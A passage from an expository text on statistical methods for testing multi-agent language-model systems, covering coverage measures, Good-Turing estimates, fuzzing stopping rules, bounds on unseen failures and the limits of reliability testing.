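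They also estimated, from the models' separate results, that a majority vote among the three models would fail in 3.6% to 6.2% of cases. That is far below the weakest model's 34% to 38%, but not clearly below GPT-5-mini's failure rate. If the program that counts the votes failed in 5% of cases, the vote would also lose most of its advantage over the middle model.

These figures depend on the operational profile, which here is the mix of substances that users ask about. Tunctürk and colleagues assumed that 20% of requests concern substances with a single hazard statement. Letting that share vary from 5% to 35% widened the range for the vote from 2.6 to 3.8 percentage points.

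The mix of simulated conditions can matter much more in the market. Suppose 10,000 random runs produce no failure, and 100 of them simulate a day with a holiday sale. The rule of three bounds the failure probability at 0.03% overall but only at 3% on sale days. If sales are ten times as common in real use as in the simulation, the overall bound rises to about 0.33%.

### Measures of coverage

If testers have no disturbance model, or the failures are too rare for random runs, they can measure coverage instead. They then have to decide what to cover.

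*State coverage* is the share of possible states that the tests have reached. Testers could divide the market's states into 1,000 cells, using ten bands each for the highest price, the suppliers' stock and the number of agents that have read a rumour. Corso and colleagues point out that many states may be unreachable, so coverage can level off far below 100%. Testers could therefore stop when more runs hardly raise the coverage.

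*Combination coverage* is the share of combinations of factors that the tests have tried. In a single step, each of 100 agents has one of eleven conditions, so there are 4,950 pairs of agents, each with 121 possible combinations of conditions. Every run tests one combination for every pair, so covering all pairs takes at least 121 runs, and covering all triples at least 1,331. These minimums are surprisingly low, but about ten out of eleven agents would suffer a disturbance in each of these runs, and the disturbances may hide one another. For example, an agent whose order fails can't start a buying panic.

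*Interaction coverage* measures which agents have influenced each other and how. FLARE's share of legal speaking orders is one version. In the market, testers could count in how many of the 9,900 sender-receiver pairs a message has changed the receiver's order.

Full coverage of pairs can still miss a failure that needs three agents, such as the circle of three aircraft, in which A passes above B, B above C, and C above A. Two encounters, one with A above B and B above C and the other with the order reversed, cover both directions for every pair. The six consistent orders together cover every combination of directions for any two pairs, but none of them contains the circle.

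Visiting a cell once isn't enough either if the agents' replies are random. If the market fails in 5% of visits to a cell, a single visit misses the failure 95% of the time.

### Estimating what nobody has seen

Coverage requires a list of everything there is to cover. The *Good-Turing estimate* does without one. It estimates the probability that the next run shows a type of behaviour never seen before:

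$$\hat{U} = \frac{f_1}{n},$$

where $f_1$ is the number of types seen exactly once in $n$ runs. If 40 types appeared once in 1,000 runs, there is about a 4% chance that the next run shows a new one. To see why, set aside each of the 1,000 runs in turn and ask whether it would have been new to someone who had seen only the other 999. The answer is yes for exactly 40 of them.

According to The Fuzzing Book's *When To Stop Fuzzing*, Alan Turing and his assistant I. J. Good developed the Good-Turing estimator while breaking the German navy's Enigma ciphers. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) quotes a guarantee that, for 1,000 independent runs, the estimate is within 16 percentage points of the true value with 95% confidence. The guarantee holds for any distribution and is very cautious, so the error will usually be smaller.

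In *STADS*, Böhme (2018) uses the estimate to decide when to stop fuzzing. He ran the fuzzer AFL on a widely used image library and counted each path through the program as a type. After 12 hours and 63.6 million inputs, 447 paths had appeared exactly once, which gives an estimate of $7 \cdot 10^{-6}$. After 24 hours and 124.8 million inputs, 95 paths had appeared exactly once, and the estimate was $8 \cdot 10^{-7}$. No input had crashed the program. Since a crash would count as a new type, the chance that the next input causes one is at most the chance that it produces any new type. A tester who accepts a risk of one in a million per input could therefore stop after a day. The time since the last new path is a much worse guide, because it can change by a factor of 10,000 within seconds.

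Böhme limits his claims to inputs that the fuzzer can generate, and AFL changes what it generates as it learns. Ten minutes into the test, AFL had covered 70.5% of the program's statements. Böhme extrapolated that coverage would be 71.7% five minutes later, but it was 83.3%. Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz (2021), in *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing*, explain that the chance of finding a given error rises during such a test, so past runs do not reliably predict the next one. *Large-Scale Empirical Analysis of Continuous Fuzzing* (2025) reports that earlier methods significantly underestimated the remaining risk for this kind of fuzzer.

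The Good-Turing estimate can also be far too high. Lee and Böhme (2025), in *Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis*, describe an imaginary program in which the 100th run enters a rarely used part and reaches about 1,000 new elements. The estimate jumps from 0.04 to 10.2, although a probability cannot exceed 1. They instead count the runs that contain at least one element seen only once, which gives 3 out of 100. On real programs, testers who waited for the original estimate to fall below a threshold wasted seven times as much time as those who used the new one.

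In the market, the estimate depends on how testers sort runs into types. No two runs produce the same half-million-word log, so if each distinct log is a type, the estimate is always 100%. If the only types are "prices tripled" and "prices didn't triple", 1,000 calm runs give an estimate of zero. A useful grouping would be in between, such as by which groups of agents bought early and in what order.

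### Stopping when the numbers look good

Testers who check the estimate after every run and stop when it first falls below their limit will tend to stop when it is too low by chance. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) gives an upper bound on the probability that the next run shows a kind of failure not yet seen, and the bound remains valid no matter when testers stop. It covers only unseen kinds because developers can repair or prepare for those they know.

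In this method, an imaginary gambler bets against the claim that a run has a chance of at least $u$ of turning up a new kind of failure. A run without one multiplies the gambler's money by $1 + \lambda u$, and a run with one multiplies it by $1 - \lambda(1-u)$, where $\lambda$ is the size of the bet. Testers can reject the claim if the money ever reaches 20 times the starting sum, because if the claim is true, the money can't grow on average and has at most a 5% chance of ever getting that high. With $u = 0.01$ and $\lambda = 1$, this takes about 300 runs in a row without a new kind of failure, the same as under the rule of three.

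New kinds of failure are common early in testing and would wipe out a single bet carried from run to run, so the method starts a new bet at every run and combines them. On records of real coding agents, Li and colleagues got tighter bounds this way than with a Good-Turing bound, whether or not that bound was corrected for repeated checks. In the basic version, testers must draw tasks independently from the mix expected in real use, so it wouldn't apply to the runs of an adaptive search.

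### From a small test to a large deployment

A system that passes 1,000 tests may still fail once it handles a million requests. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) predict such failures by measuring how likely each test prompt is to produce a bad answer, even if no bad answer appears. They then extrapolate from the ten riskiest prompts.

They assume that the highest probability $p$ among $n$ prompts grows in a regular way, with $-\log p$ following a power law in $n$. Suppose the riskiest of 100 prompts has a 0.1% chance of producing a bad answer, and the riskiest of 1,000 has a 1% chance. Then $-\log p$ has fallen by a third, and if it falls by another third with every tenfold increase, the forecasts are:

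| Prompts | Highest chance of a bad answer |
|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1% (measured) |
| 1,000 | 1% (measured) |
| 10,000 | 4.6% |
| 100,000 | 13% |
| 1,000,000 | 26% |

Jones and colleagues tested the method on several Claude models, using requests for dangerous chemical and biological information. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the highest risk among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across a wider set of tests, the method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler statistical model.

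The forecasts assume that deployment prompts come from the same distribution as the test prompts, which may not hold if attackers adapt. Jones and colleagues could usually read the probability of a bad answer directly from the model, but testers of the market would have to rerun each disturbance sequence many times. At $5 a run, running 900 sequences 100 times each would cost $450,000. A critical mass of panicking agents could also make the risk jump where the formula predicts smooth growth.

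### Can testing ever be enough?

In 1993, Butler and Finelli, and separately Littlewood and Strigini, argued that testing alone cannot establish the extreme reliability that life-critical software needs. Showing a failure rate below one per billion hours takes three billion hours without a failure, by the rule of three. Jets worldwide fly more than 75 million hours a year, according to Katz and colleagues, so this would take about 40 years even if every jet carried the software. Butler and Finelli also argued that combining several separately written programs does not solve the problem, because testing cannot show that they fail independently at such low rates.

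Littlewood and Strigini give a Bayesian calculation for an assessor who starts out considering every failure probability equally likely. After $n$ runs without a failure, the chance that the next $n$ runs all pass is $(n+1)/(2n+1)$. This is about 50% for large $n$, so a million successful runs would give only even odds that the next million all pass.

Others reply that assessors rarely start with no evidence. They may have some from the design, from formal analysis of some parts, or from earlier versions. In *conservative Bayesian inference*, assessors state only the beliefs they can defend and assume the worst about everything else. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) extends this approach to tests that may not be independent. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako, 2025) derives the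 worst-case probability that software will keep running without failure.

In a simple version, an assessor believes with probability $c$ that the system cannot fail at all. If it can fail, let $s$ be its chance of passing $n$ runs. After $n$ successful runs, the chance of passing another $n$ is at least

$$\min_{s} \frac{c + (1-c)\,s^2}{c + (1-c)\,s}.$$

With $c = 0.9$, this is 97%. With $c = 0.1$, it is 48%, about the same as for an assessor with no prior evidence. The dispute is therefore about whether anyone can justify a high $c$ before testing starts.

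The sceptics seem to have the better case for the market as it stands, because nobody has good grounds for being 90% sure that 100 language models can never start a panic. But testers can change the market so that such confidence is justified. If an ordinary program rejects every order above a price of 29, testers can check its few lines of code by hand and confirm that no sale can reach 30. A panic might then empty the shelves instead of raising prices, so they would still have to search for shortages.
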